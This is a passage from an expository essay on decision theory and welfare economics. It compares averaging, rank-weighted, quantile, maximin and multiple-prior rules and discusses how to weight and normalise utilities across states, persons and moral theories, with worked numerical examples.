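$$\lambda_k=r\!\left(\tfrac{n-k+1}{n}\right)-r\!\left(\tfrac{n-k}{n}\right).$$

For three people and $r(p)=p^2$, the weights from worst to best are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. Gajdos and Weymark point out that the equally-distributed equivalent then has the same form as the certainty equivalent in Yaari's theory. Weights of this kind also give the Gini index of inequality. With incomes of (10, 20, 30, 40), the weights are 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, and the equivalent is 18.75, which is 25 percent below the mean, so the Gini index is 0.25. For (15, 20, 30, 35), the equivalent is 20.625 and the index is 0.175, in line with the Lorenz ranking of the two distributions.

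Rank-weighted rules break separability. Return to Ann and Bob, with Cecil in the third place and weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9.

| Cecil has | Value with (4, 4) | Value with (2, 8) | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0 × 5 + 4 × 3 + 4 × 1)/9 = 16/9 | (0 × 5 + 2 × 3 + 8 × 1)/9 = 14/9 | (4, 4) |
| 10 | (4 × 5 + 4 × 3 + 10 × 1)/9 = 42/9 | (2 × 5 + 8 × 3 + 10 × 1)/9 = 44/9 | (2, 8) |

Moving from (4, 4) to (2, 8) costs Ann 2 and gives Bob 4. When Cecil has 0, Ann is in the middle and Bob at the top, so each unit Ann loses counts three times as much as each unit Bob gains, and the move is ranked as worse. When Cecil has 10, Ann is at the bottom and Bob in the middle, so the ratio falls to 5 to 3 and the move is ranked as better. The verdict changes because Cecil's utility affects Ann's and Bob's ranks. If the three persons are replaced by three equally likely states, a chooser who follows the same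 rule violates the sure-thing principle. It is disputed whether this kind of influence is easier to defend for persons or for states.

These rules do satisfy a weaker requirement. Two lists of utilities are comonotonic if no position is ahead of another in one list and behind it in the other. Under comonotonic independence, a decision maker who is indifferent between two comonotonic lists is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. For example, (0, 4, 4) and (0, 2, 10) are both worth 16/9, and so is their half-and-half mixture, (0, 3, 7). The list (0, 10, 2) is also worth 16/9, but it reverses the order of the last two positions in (0, 2, 10). Mixing these two lists equally gives (0, 6, 6), which is worth 24/9. A chooser would recognise this as hedging, because each gamble does well where the other does badly. Comonotonic independence also means that changes in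 Cecil's utility don't affect the choice as long as they leave everybody's place the same. The choice of (2, 8) is better by 2/9 whether Cecil has 10 or 1,000.

A rank-weighted value is also an average minus a penalty for spread, which is why philosophers have usually classed the rule as egalitarian. The list (100, 200, 300) has an average of 200 and a Gini index of 2/9, and its value is 200 minus 2/9 of 200, or about 156. In *Relative Priority*, Buchak defends the same ranking without holding that inequality is bad in itself. A chain's strength may depend only on its weakest link, but differences between the links are not a further factor in its strength. Similarly, Buchak argues, how well a society is doing may depend more on its worse-off members, although nothing matters except how each person fares. The weights attach to ranks, so swapping two people's positions doesn't change the value,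 and the rule satisfies anonymity.

Adding a constant to everybody's utility never changes a rank-weighted comparison, but it can change a comparison that uses a prioritarian function such as the logarithm. The pairs (4, 4) and (2, 8) have equal sums of logarithms. Adding 10 to each utility turns them into (14, 14) and (12, 18), and the unequal pair now has the higher sum, because 12 × 18 = 216 and 14 × 14 = 196. Since von Neumann-Morgenstern utility has an arbitrary zero point, a planner who starts from it can use rank weights without first finding a meaningful zero, but still needs to compare levels and gains between people. Buchak also allows a planner to combine the two approaches by taking a rank-weighted average of a concave function of utility.

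### Quantiles

The $\alpha$-quantile of a distribution is the smallest level $z$ such that at least a share $\alpha$ of the positions have $z$ or less:

$$Q_\alpha=\min\{z: F(z)\ge\alpha\}.$$

The median is the 0.5-quantile. Manski proposed in 1988 that a chooser might maximise a quantile of utility, and Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, set out the axioms for such a chooser. Under one of them, every gamble has a pivotal event, which determines the outcome that matters. Changing the other outcomes makes no difference to the chooser as long as the better ones stay better than the pivotal outcome and the worse ones stay worse. An employee who maximises the median treats moderate success as pivotal. If amazing success were worth 7,000 instead of 7, and failure −1,000 instead of 1, the start-up would still be worth 4 to that employee.

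The planner's rule is older, and Kevin Roberts called it positional dictatorship in 1980 because the social ranking follows the utility of whoever holds one fixed place in the order from worst off to best off. Different people can hold that place under different policies, so no particular person is the dictator.

#### What quantiles gain

A quantile depends only on the order of the utilities, whereas an average also depends on the sizes of the gaps between them. If we take the square root of each utility in the example, the flat 4 becomes 2 and the average for the start-up or Policy X becomes about 1.94, so the flat option now has the higher average. Every quantile still ranks the options as before, because taking square roots doesn't change the order of the utilities.

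Quantiles are essentially the only rules that satisfy ordinal covariance and respect stochastic dominance. Ordinal covariance, the starting point of *Ordinal aggregation and quantiles* (Chambers 2007), requires that if everyone's utility goes through the same increasing function, social utility goes through that function too. *Quantiles and Medians*, also by Chambers, shows that these two conditions characterise quantiles when the weights of the positions are given.

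The reason is easiest to see with $n$ people whose utilities all differ. Suppose a rule gave (1, 2, 6) the value 3, as averaging does. Some increasing function keeps 1, 2 and 6 fixed but moves 3 to 3.5. Applying it leaves the distribution unchanged, so the value must stay 3, but ordinal covariance requires it to become 3.5. The value must therefore be one of the levels in the list. Since an increasing function can turn any ordered list of $n$ different levels into any other, the rule must always pick the level at the same place in the order.

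A chooser needs only a ranking of outcomes to use a quantile, which suits outcomes such as careers or letter grades, where people can say which is better but not by how much. A planner must also compare levels of well-being between people, because otherwise there is no order from worst off to best off and so no quantile. But the planner does not need to compare the sizes of people's gains.

Averages can also fail to exist. Suppose a gamble gives utility 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each outcome contributes 1 to the average, so the sum is infinite, but the median is 2 and the 0.9-quantile is 16. Quantiles resist extreme outcomes, which is one reason practitioners like them. Fadina, Liu and Wang (2023) note that banks and insurers use them as a standard regulatory measure of risk, called Value-at-Risk.

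#### What quantiles lose

A quantile rule ignores gains and losses except at the chosen quantile. If three people have (0, 4, 4), raising the first person to 4 leaves the median at 4, so a planner who looks only at the median sees no improvement. Manski's repair is to compare options at a sequence of quantiles, moving to the next whenever they tie. If one option stochastically dominates the other, this rule favours the dominating one, provided the sequence reaches a quantile where they differ.

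Checking quantiles in sequence still doesn't allow trade-offs between places in the distribution. A planner who checks the median first will choose (0, 4.01, 4.01) over (4, 4, 100), because a gain of 0.01 at the median outweighs any loss elsewhere. In the job example, the medians are equal, so the choice depends on which quantile the employee checks next. An employee who checks the 0.1-quantile stays in the dull job, and one who checks the 0.9-quantile joins the start-up.

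Quantiles can also conflict with the principle of transfers. If three people have 3, 4 and 9, moving 1 from the poorest to the middle person leaves them with 2, 5 and 9. The median rises from 4 to 5, but the Lorenz curve falls, and every planner who is inequality-averse in Atkinson's sense thinks the change makes things worse. Rostek accordingly advises against quantile rules where the spread of outcomes matters, and notes that they do not capture a preference for diversification.

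Manski and Mullahy still associate a lower quantile with more aversion to inequality, but in a different sense from Atkinson's. They call one distribution more spread out than another if it has more weight at or below each level up to some crossing point, and less weight at or below each level beyond it. The averages need not be equal, so the start-up counts as more spread out than the dull job even though its average is higher. Choosers who maximise a quantile up to 0.2 prefer the job, those between 0.2 and 0.7 are indifferent, and those above 0.7 prefer the start-up. When two distributions cross once, lowering the quantile shifts a decision maker's preference only towards the less spread-out option.

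### Quantiles in health policy

The UK's National Health Service uses average valuations of health states in deciding which treatments to fund. Manski and Mullahy examined what would happen if it used quantiles instead. Their data come from the survey behind the UK's new valuations, in which 1,200 people each valued ten of 102 health states. Respondents compared time in a given state with time in full health. Full health has value 1 and death has value 0, so ten years in a state valued at 0.5 are as good as five years in full health. A negative value means the respondent considers the state worse than being dead.

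A five-digit code describes each health state. The digits stand for mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression, each rated from 1 (no problems) to 5 (unable, or extreme problems). Manski and Mullahy report quantiles as ranges because the survey measured each answer only approximately.

| Health state | Mean | 0.25-quantile | Median | 0.75-quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
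| 12244 | 0.244 | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| 55333 | 0.228 | below 0 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| 35143 | 0.228 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.50 to 0.60 |
| 55424 | −0.066 | below 0 | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.35 to 0.45 |

People in state 55333 cannot walk or look after themselves, and have moderate problems in the other three respects. People in state 35143 can get about with moderate difficulty and carry on their usual activities, but they cannot look after themselves and are in severe pain. The two states have the same mean value. State 55333 has the higher median but the lower 0.25-quantile, because at least a quarter of the people who valued it considered it worse than death. If a treatment moved patients from 35143 to 55333, a planner who used the mean would see no benefit, one who used the median would see a gain, and one who used the 0.25-quantile would see harm.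 State 55424 is worse than death by the mean but better than death by the median.

The evidence is illustrative. Fewer than 90 people valued each of the health states 55333 and 35143, so each 0.25-quantile depends on the answers of about twenty people. Manski and Mullahy also had to approximate the ranges with a simpler method than the survey's design calls for. Still, the mean and the median rank 12244 and 55333 in opposite orders, so the choice of rule matters even when everybody agrees about the data.

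Very low valuations are a particular problem for the mean. The survey does not record values below −1, although some people may regard a state as far worse than that. Analysts often estimate the missing values with a Tobit model, which assumes they follow a normal distribution, and the estimated mean depends on that assumption. The median depends on it only if at least half the respondents are at the limit. Some people also think a few extremely negative answers should not have a large influence on national policy. But the people who give those answers may be the ones who would suffer most in that state, and a planner who uses the median ignores how badly they would fare.

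### The worst case

Under maximin, a chooser picks the gamble whose worst outcome is best. In the social version, which the philosopher John Rawls defended in *A Theory of Justice*, a planner picks the policy under which the worst-off members of society do best. Rawls applied the rule to what he called primary goods, such as rights, opportunities and income, rather than utility, and he gave equal basic liberties priority over the rule.

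Both versions are limiting cases of the rules above. The minimum is the lowest quantile, and it is also the rank-weighted rule that puts all the weight on the worst place. Buchak compares the rules by how much the best-off person must gain to make up for the worst-off person losing one unit. Under averaging, one unit is enough. With weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9 from worst-off to best-off, the gain must be five units, and under maximin no gain is large enough.

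Maximin needs only an ordering of outcomes, as all quantile rules do. It is the only one of them that never favours a transfer from a poorer person to a richer one. Every other quantile rule favours moving a little from the worst-off person to the person at the chosen quantile, as the move from (3, 4, 9) to (2, 5, 9) showed for the median. So a planner who wants both ordinal comparisons and the principle of transfers has to focus on the worst-off person.

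A drawback of maximin is that it ignores probabilities and population shares, except for whether they are zero. If the chance of failure at the start-up were one in a million instead of one in five, its value under maximin would still be 1. Rostek reports the common criticism that a person who followed maximin would never invest money or drive a car. Maximin also ignores everyone above the minimum, so it treats (1, 1, 1) and (1, 5, 9) as equally good. Rawls preferred a refinement, leximin, which compares the second worst-off if the worst-off tie, then the third, and so on. This is the same as comparing quantiles from the bottom up.

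### Sets of weights

Another bridge between averages and worst cases uses several sets of weights at once. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler described a chooser who does not have one probability for each state, but considers a whole set of probability assignments possible. The chooser works out a gamble's expected utility under each assignment and judges the gamble by the lowest result. Suppose the employee thinks the chance of failure is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.3, with any extra chance of failure coming out of the chance of moderate success. At 0.3 the start-up's expected utility is

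$$0.3(1)+0.4(4)+0.29(6)+0.01(7)=3.71,$$

so the employee stays in the job. This differs from maximin, which would put the start-up at 1 for any positive chance of failure.

For a planner, *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* uses the same formula with welfare weights on persons:

$$W(x)=\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\sum_i \pi_i x_i.$$

Here $x_i$ is person $i$'s utility, $\Pi$ is a collection of lists of weights, each list adding up to 1, and $W$ is the lowest weighted total that any list in $\Pi$ gives. If $\Pi$ contains only the list of equal weights, $W$ is the average. If it contains every possible list, $W$ is the minimum, since the lowest total comes from putting all the weight on the worst-off person. Rank weights that favour the worse off are an intermediate case. For example, let $\Pi$ consist of the six ways of assigning the weights 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9 to three people. The lowest total always comes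 from giving 5/9 to the worst off and 1/9 to the best off, so $W$ is the rank-weighted value.

The paper aims to let the set of weights depend on how well society is doing. The idea is modeled on triage, the sorting of patients when there is too little equipment for everyone. Hospitals ordinarily give considerable priority to the sickest patients, but emergency guidelines often direct scarce equipment to those it is most likely to save. The main goal of New York State's 2015 guidelines for ventilators in a flu pandemic was to save the most lives.

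Two patients need the same ventilator, which would double either one's chance of survival. Without it, the weaker patient has a 0.1 chance and the stronger one 0.5. Giving it to the stronger patient produces chances of (0.1, 1), with an average of 0.55 and a minimum of 0.1. Giving it to the weaker patient produces (0.2, 0.5), with an average of 0.35 and a minimum of 0.2. A planner who uses the average in a crisis, defined as social welfare below 0.4, and the minimum otherwise has no consistent choice here. If the planner uses the average, the stronger patient gets the ventilator and welfare is 0.55, so there is no crisis and the planner should have used the minimum. If the planner uses the minimum, the weaker patient gets it and welfare is 0.2, so there is a crisis and the planner should have used the average.

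To remove the inconsistency, the authors require the welfare level that fixes the weights to be the same as the level those weights produce. In their main illustration, welfare $v$ is a blend of the average $\bar x$ and the minimum, with more weight on the minimum as $v$ rises:

$$v=(1-v)\,\bar x+v\,x_{\min},\qquad\text{so}\qquad v=\frac{\bar x}{1+\bar x-x_{\min}}.$$

For the two patients, $v$ is about 0.38 if the stronger one gets the ventilator and 0.30 if the weaker one does, so the stronger one gets it.

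With many patients and the same survival chances, the planner's priority depends on the share of weaker patients. If there are ventilators for half the patients, the planner treats the weaker patients first when they make up less than 18.75 percent of the total, and the stronger ones first when they make up more. If there are ventilators for only a fifth, the threshold falls to 15 percent. When there are too few ventilators to treat all the weaker patients, some of them have a survival chance of 0.1 under any policy, so no policy can raise the minimum and the ranking depends on the average.

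The axiom behind this behaviour requires that if an unequal outcome is better than one in which everyone has the same utility, it remains better when all utilities shrink in proportion. Under the reverse axiom, the set of weights grows as welfare falls, and the worst off get more priority in bad times. It has been suggested that this might suit vaccination, where early doses go to the most vulnerable and later ones to wherever they do the most good. Rank-weighted rules and Atkinson's family satisfy both axioms, because their rankings do not change when all utilities rise or fall in proportion.

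The set $\Pi$ means something different in each field. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory, the set is large because the chooser does not know which probabilities are right, and evidence could make it smaller. A planner may know exactly how many patients there are and how ill each one is. The set then expresses only how much priority the planner gives to the worst off, so more evidence about the patients would not change it.

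## Where do the weights on states and on persons come from?

A chooser who averages across states needs a probability for each state, and a planner who averages across people needs a weight for each person. Probabilities and population shares both add up to 1, but evidence affects them differently. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 30 percent chance of carrying a certain gene. A reliable test moves that probability close to 0 or 1, because the patient either carries the gene or does not. If instead 30 percent of a country's people carry the gene, testing more of them makes the estimate more precise but leaves it near 30 percent.

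Economists speak of risk when the probabilities are given, as in roulette, and of uncertainty when they are not, as in a bet on a horse race. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, explain that von Neumann and Morgenstern dealt only with risk, and that Savage extended expected utility to uncertainty in 1954. Savage proved that if a person's preferences among gambles satisfy seven axioms, the person chooses as if maximising expected utility with a particular set of probabilities. Economists call these subjective probabilities, and two people can have different ones for the same race.

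Giving everyone the same weight is a moral choice that census data alone cannot justify, and some planners choose otherwise. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, let a group's weight differ from its share of the population. Suppose a group that makes up 20 percent of the population gets a weight of 0.4, and the other 80 percent get 0.6. An improvement for one member of the smaller group then counts as much as the same improvement for about 2.7 people in the larger group.

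A chooser who assigns a state a higher probability because more is at stake in it confuses how likely the state is with how much it matters. An observer can easily make the same mistake, because the two affect choices in the same way.

### Why choices reveal only a product

If the utility of an outcome may depend on the state, an observer who sees only choices can learn the product of probability and utility in each state, but not the two factors. Suppose two states are equally likely, and a gamble has utility 10 in the first state and 4 in the second. Now multiply every utility in the first state by 0.625 and every utility in the second by 2.5, and change the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2:

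$$0.5(10)+0.5(4)=0.8(6.25)+0.2(10)=7.$$

A gamble with utilities 6 and 9 is likewise worth 7.5 under both descriptions. The same holds for every other gamble, so both descriptions fit every choice the person could make. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, gives the general formula. Choose any positive number $a(s)$ for each state, divide the utilities in state $s$ by $a(s)$, and replace the probability $\pi(s)$ by

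$$\sigma(s)=\frac{\pi(s)\,a(s)}{\sum_t \pi(t)\,a(t)}.$$

The ranking of gambles stays the same. In the example, $a$ is 1.6 in the first state and 0.4 in the second.

The 10 and the 4 could also be the utilities of Ann and Bob under some policy. One description gives Ann and Bob equal weight and the other gives Ann four times Bob's weight, but both produce the same ranking of policies. Mongin and Pivato conclude that weights on persons are meaningless unless something restricts the utility numbers. This includes the weights in Harsanyi's argument that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities. The principle that everyone counts equally therefore has no definite meaning until the planner fixes the units of utility.

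Choices reveal neither the levels nor the units of utility. Adding 100 to every utility in one state raises the value of every gamble by the same amount, so it changes no choice. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that choices leave these levels undetermined even when the observer knows the probabilities. Adding 100 to Bob's utility under every policy doesn't change a comparison of averages either, because averaging needs only comparisons of gains and losses. But it can change which policy maximin or a rank-weighted rule favors, because it may move Bob from worst off to best off.

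### What bets reveal about beliefs

People often use bets to find out what an expert believes, but a standard example in decision theory shows how this can go wrong. Mrs Smith must have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Her husband is a surgeon, so she would like to know what he thinks of her chances, and a decision theorist offers to work it out from his bets. Mr Smith thinks the chances are even, but Baccelli describes several ways in which grief could distort his bets.

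In one version, Mr Smith would enjoy money half as much if his wife's operation failed and she died. A prize of £100 has utility 100 if the operation succeeds and 50 if it fails. If he thinks success and failure are equally likely, he bets like someone who values money the same in both cases and gives the operation a two-thirds chance of success. In another version, nothing would matter to him after his wife's death. He would then pay nothing for a bet on failure, and the theorist would conclude that he thinks failure is impossible.

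In a third version, Mr Smith would become more cautious if his wife died, so that £$x$ has utility $x$ if she lives and $\sqrt{x}$ if she dies. Suppose he can bet either that the operation fails, which has probability 0.5, or on an event of probability 0.1 that can occur only if it succeeds. With a prize of £100, the bet on failure has expected utility 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the other bet has 0.1 × 100 = 10. With a prize of £9, the figures are 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. So the event he seems to think more likely depends on the size of the prize. Savage's axioms rule out this pattern, so the theorist would at least notice that something was wrong. In the other two versions, Mr Smith's bets satisfy every axiom.

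Savage's theorem gives a single set of probabilities because it represents preferences with a utility function that is the same in every state. Baccelli points out that the axioms guarantee that such a function exists, but not that it is the person's actual utility function. Unless we assume that it is, the person's choices show only that certain events have a probability above zero. This assumption is convenient for inferring beliefs, but economists who study insurance commonly drop it because the value of money may depend on a person's health.

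A different remedy is to ask about choices that nobody could really offer. In 1980 Karni and Schmeidler proposed adding preferences among lotteries whose prizes combine a state with an outcome, and *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* generalises their result. The theorist could ask Mr Smith to imagine that his wife is known to have an even chance of surviving her operation. If he would then value an extra £10 if she lives as much as an extra £20 if she dies, money is worth half as much to him after her death. If he makes the same trade-off when betting on the real operation, he must think her real chances are even too. Baccelli argues that any complete solution must go beyond actual choices in a similar way. The method assumes that people have reliable preferences about these imaginary situations.

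### How to put people on a common scale

The corresponding question for persons is whether you would rather be Ann, with her tastes and one income, or Bob, with his tastes and another income. You have to imagine having another person's preferences to answer it. Mongin and Pivato doubt that anyone can do this fully, because nobody can take on all the relevant features of Cleopatra or Shakespeare.

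A planner could use money as the common scale instead. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) considers two people bargaining over one item, which the first values at $100 and the second at $50. If each would pay that much, giving the item to the first person seems reasonable. But a rule that ignores the scale of each person's utility must treat both people as if they valued the item at $50. Using dollars assumes that a dollar matters equally to both people, which is doubtful if one is much richer.

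#### Normalising by range

Another approach sets the scale by a formula. Relative utilitarianism gives 0 to each person's worst option and 1 to the best, then adds up the utilities. Similarly, in range voting each voter scores every candidate from 0 to 1, and the highest total wins. Savage's assumption that every outcome has the same utility in all states formally does the same for states, because it implies that the best outcome has the same utility in every state, and so does the worst.

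Dhillon and Mertens characterised relative utilitarianism in 1999 with weaker versions of the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. Arrow had proved that no rule can satisfy all his conditions, one of which is that the social ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, questions this condition with an example. Suppose Ann's utilities for three options are 1, 0 and 0.6, and Bob's are 0, 1 and 0.6. The third option has the highest total, 1.2 against 1 for each of the others. If both people put the third option at 0.4, its total falls to 0.8, the lowest. Each person ranks the options in the same order in both cases, so Arrow's condition forbids the change in the social ranking, though the change seems reasonable. Brandl extends relative utilitarianism to people who hold different beliefs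 by also averaging their probabilities. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) lists six earlier sets of axioms for relative utilitarianism and adds a new one.

The normalisation depends on which options are on the list. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that adding or deleting a dominated option can change the result, as Arrow observed in 1951. Suppose Ann's utilities for options A and B are 1 and 0, and Bob's are 0 and 1, so the options tie. Now add an option C that both like less than A and B, with utility −1 for Ann and −0.25 for Bob. After rescaling each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1, Ann has 1 for A and 0.5 for B, while Bob has 0.2 and 1. B now has the higher total, 1.5 to 1.2.

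#### Normalising by variance

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, object that the range depends only on the highest and lowest utilities. They propose scaling everyone's utilities to have the same variance. In the following example, Ann's and Bob's utilities have the same range, but Ann regards every option as either excellent or terrible, while Bob regards two of them as middling.

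| Option | Ann's utility | Bob's utility | Total, equal ranges | Total, equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.41 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.41 |

In the last column, each person's utilities are scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so Ann's are 1 and −1, and Bob's are 1.41, 0 and −1.41. Options A and D tie when the ranges are equal, but D is better when the variances are equal, because equalising the variances gives more weight to Bob's strong feelings about a few options.

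Cotton-Barratt and colleagues defend normalising by variance with a principle of equal say, under which everyone should have equal influence on the decision. They also consider methods that equalise the distance from the average option to the best one, or from the worst option to the average. These methods give different influence to two people whose preferences are mirror images, which seems unfair. Normalising by variance treats mirror images alike, but it requires a way of counting options, since listing the same option twice under different names would change the variances. They suggest weighting the options by how likely the decision maker was, before any evidence, to face them, so a planner who follows this advice needs probabilities before comparing people.

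It is also unclear how to interpret a normalised scale. It might measure how strongly people feel, but that is implausible if some people care more than others about almost everything. Normalising might instead be a fair procedure that stops people with extreme preferences from dominating, or a way to reach agreement when there is no fact about whose feelings are stronger.

People can also try to influence a normalisation by lying about their utilities. If Bob falsely reports a utility of 0 for options B and C, the totals with equal ranges become 1, 1, 0 and 1, so his favourite option, D, which had lost to B, now ties with A and B. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post by a collaborator on this research, says that every normalisation is open to lying unless it gives one person all the power. A chooser normalising across states does not have this problem, because states do not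 report utilities.

#### Averaging choices instead of utilities

Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey avoid the need for a common scale by averaging choices. In one of their examples, two equally large groups choose between options a and b. Option a is the choice of 90 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second. If b gives everyone utility 0, and a gives 1 to those who prefer it and −1 to those who do not, the two groups' average utilities sum to 0.4, so a utilitarian planner picks a. If preferences in the second group are three times as strong, the sum is −0.4 and the planner picks b. Choice data cannot distinguish these cases, because multiplying all of a person's utilities by three does not change what that person chooses.

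Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey's planner chooses a with probability 0.6 in both cases, the average of 0.9 and 0.3. They prove that a planner must average people's choice probabilities in this way, possibly with unequal weights, to preserve everything those probabilities have in common. For example, if everyone is at least twice as likely to pick one option as another, the planner must be too. The drawbacks are that the planner has to choose at random, and that the strength of people's preferences affects the decision only if the planner allows for it in the weights.

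### Learning how preferences are distributed

A planner cannot put weights to use without knowing what people want. Manski and Mullahy explain why observing people's choices leaves much of this unknown. A person's choice shows that they like the chosen option at least as much as the others on offer, but not how they rank the rest. Suppose 60 percent of people choose option a from three options, 30 percent choose b and 10 percent choose c. Those who chose b prefer it to c, and those who chose c prefer it to b, but the 60 percent who chose a might prefer either. The share who prefer b to c could therefore be anything from 30 to 90 percent, so the data give little indication of which would be more popular if the planner withdrew a. Economists can narrow the range by assuming that preferences follow a particular pattern, but Manski and Mullahy consider the assumptions needed for an exact answer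 unrealistically strong.

They expect more from surveys, because researchers can ask about choices that people never face. On their health scale, a healthy year counts the same for everybody. Suppose a respondent would prefer ten years in some poor state of health to five healthy years, but would prefer six healthy years to the ten. The utility of the ten years is then between 5 and 6. If 35 percent of respondents have a utility below 4 and 55 percent have one below 5, the median is between 4 and 5, whatever the shape of the distribution within those limits. This assumes that the respondents are a random sample.

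People may not do what they say they would do, partly because a survey question leaves out information they would have in a real decision. Manski has suggested asking respondents for their probability of choosing each option. A respondent might then give one treatment a 70 percent chance and the other 30 percent, so even one person's answer can be a distribution over the options.

### A population inside one person

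The mathematics of populations can also describe one person whose tastes vary and who may not know what they will be. Suppose coffee accounts for 60 percent of the choices between coffee and tea in a canteen. The data could come from one person who wants coffee on 60 percent of days, or from many people, 60 percent of whom always want coffee. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey point out that the same choice frequencies allow both interpretations. Researchers would have to follow individuals over time to tell which is right. The interpretations differ in who loses if the canteen stops serving tea. One person with varying tastes would miss it on two days in five, whereas in a population with fixed tastes, two people in five would miss it every day and the others never would.

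The economist David Kreps showed in 1979 that unknown future tastes can play the part of states. Kreps considered someone who chooses a menu now and an item from it later. A person may prefer a menu with both steak and fish to one with only steak and also to one with only fish. Someone who already knew which they would want would be equally happy with a menu that contained only that dish. Kreps assumed that a larger menu is never worse. He also assumed that if adding some items to a menu brings no benefit, adding them still brings none after the menu has grown in other ways. A person who satisfies these assumptions values a menu $M$ as if by the formula

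$$V(M)=\sum_s \pi(s)\max_{x\in M}u_s(x),$$

where each $s$ is a possible future taste and $u_s$ is the utility function that goes with it.

For example, suppose a person is equally likely to have either of two tastes in the future. With one, steak has utility 10 and fish 4, and with the other, steak has 2 and fish 8. A menu with only one of the dishes has an expected utility of 6, and a menu with both has 0.5(10) + 0.5(8) = 9. A planner who runs a canteen for a population divided equally between these two tastes gets the same numbers, since people pick their own favourites. But the canteen must serve both dishes at once, while the single person will only order one of them.

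Choices among menus also do not reveal the probabilities of the tastes. If we change the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2 and rescale the utilities as before, the menus are still worth 6, 6 and 9. Kreps's formula leaves the probabilities out because they can be included in the utilities. Other people cannot observe a taste as easily as the weather, so a forecast of it is harder to check.

#### Moral theories as members of a society

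A person may also be unsure which moral theory is right. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, treat part of this problem as one of voting, with theories as the voters. A common proposal is to multiply an action's choiceworthiness under each theory (the strength of the reasons for it) by the person's credence, or degree of belief, in that theory, add up the results, and choose the action with the highest total. This total has the form of both an expected utility and a weighted sum across people.

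Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, give an example about a firefighting robot that can reach only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the room on the right, and there is a 50 percent chance that four people are in the room on the left. Under a utilitarian theory with a credence of 0.99, going left has a value of −1 and going right −2. A theory with a credence of 0.01 treats saving a person in visible danger as a near-absolute duty, and puts the values at −10,000 and −1,000. The totals are

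$$0.99(-1)+0.01(-10{,}000)=-100.99,\qquad 0.99(-2)+0.01(-1{,}000)=-11.98.$$

The robot therefore goes right because of a theory with a credence of 1 percent. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Szabo and colleagues propose using the credence-weighted median instead of the average, which makes the robot go left. They assume that the theories already share a scale, so the large numbers are meaningful and should not be normalised away.

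Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that the choice of scale can determine which theory prevails. Total and average utilitarianism can disagree when population size varies. If we set the scale so that they agree about differences between worlds with one inhabitant, total utilitarianism determines the answer to almost every question about population size, because adding up billions of people makes its stakes much larger. If we set it so that they agree about differences between worlds with $10^{100}$ people, average utilitarianism determines almost every answer. Rescaling one theory relative to the other has the same effect as changing our credences in them.

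Normalising by range does not always help. Someone might have 99 percent credence in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1 percent in a theory that forbids all lying. With equal ranges, lying is as bad under the second theory as those ten billion lives are under the first. It would then be wrong to lie to a murderer at the door to save one's family. Normalising by variance reduces the influence of a theory that puts almost every action into one of two categories.

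Credences in moral theories resemble the probabilities of states because they are beliefs that arguments and evidence can change, and because at most one of two conflicting complete theories is true. But choiceworthiness is on a different scale for each theory, as utility is for each person, so the problem of comparing scales arises here too. The moral reason for giving everyone an equal say is harder to extend to theories, because ignoring a person's preferences can be unfair to that person, whereas a theory can't be treated unfairly. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge this objection, and they disagree about whether equal say bears on how theories really compare. They still think the principle may be useful for making decisions, since without it a theory that hardly anyone believes could determine almost every decision.

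## Can one person's choice behind a veil of ignorance settle what is best for all?

A policy is a gamble for a person who chooses it without knowing which member of the society they will be. Being Ann is one state and being Bob is another. Several economists and philosophers have argued that the best policy for a society is the one such a person would choose in their own interest. Philosophers, following Rawls, say this person is behind a veil of ignorance, and economists call them an impartial observer.

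Mongin and Pivato illustrate the appeal of the veil of ignorance with a poor person who recommends a distribution of income that heavily favours the poor. Outsiders cannot tell whether the person is motivated by justice or self-interest. If the person did not know their own income, or anything else about themselves that might sway them, self-interest could not explain the recommendation.

The recommendation still depends on how the observer chooses among gambles. Behind the veil, choosing Buchak's Policy X is like taking the start-up gamble, and choosing Policy Y is like taking the dull but secure job. An observer who averages over the possible outcomes picks X, but a more cautious one may pick Y.

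### Harsanyi's impartial observer

In William Vickrey's 1945 version of the idea, the observer imagines living in each person's circumstances, but with the observer's own preferences. If the incomes are 10, 20, 30 and 40 and the observer has logarithmic utility, an equal chance of each income is worth a sure 22.1 to the observer. Atkinson's equally-distributed equivalent is therefore this observer's certainty equivalent. Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2009), in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, note that such an observer needs to know little about other people. But other people's preferences play no part in the judgement, and two observers with different preferences will usually disagree.

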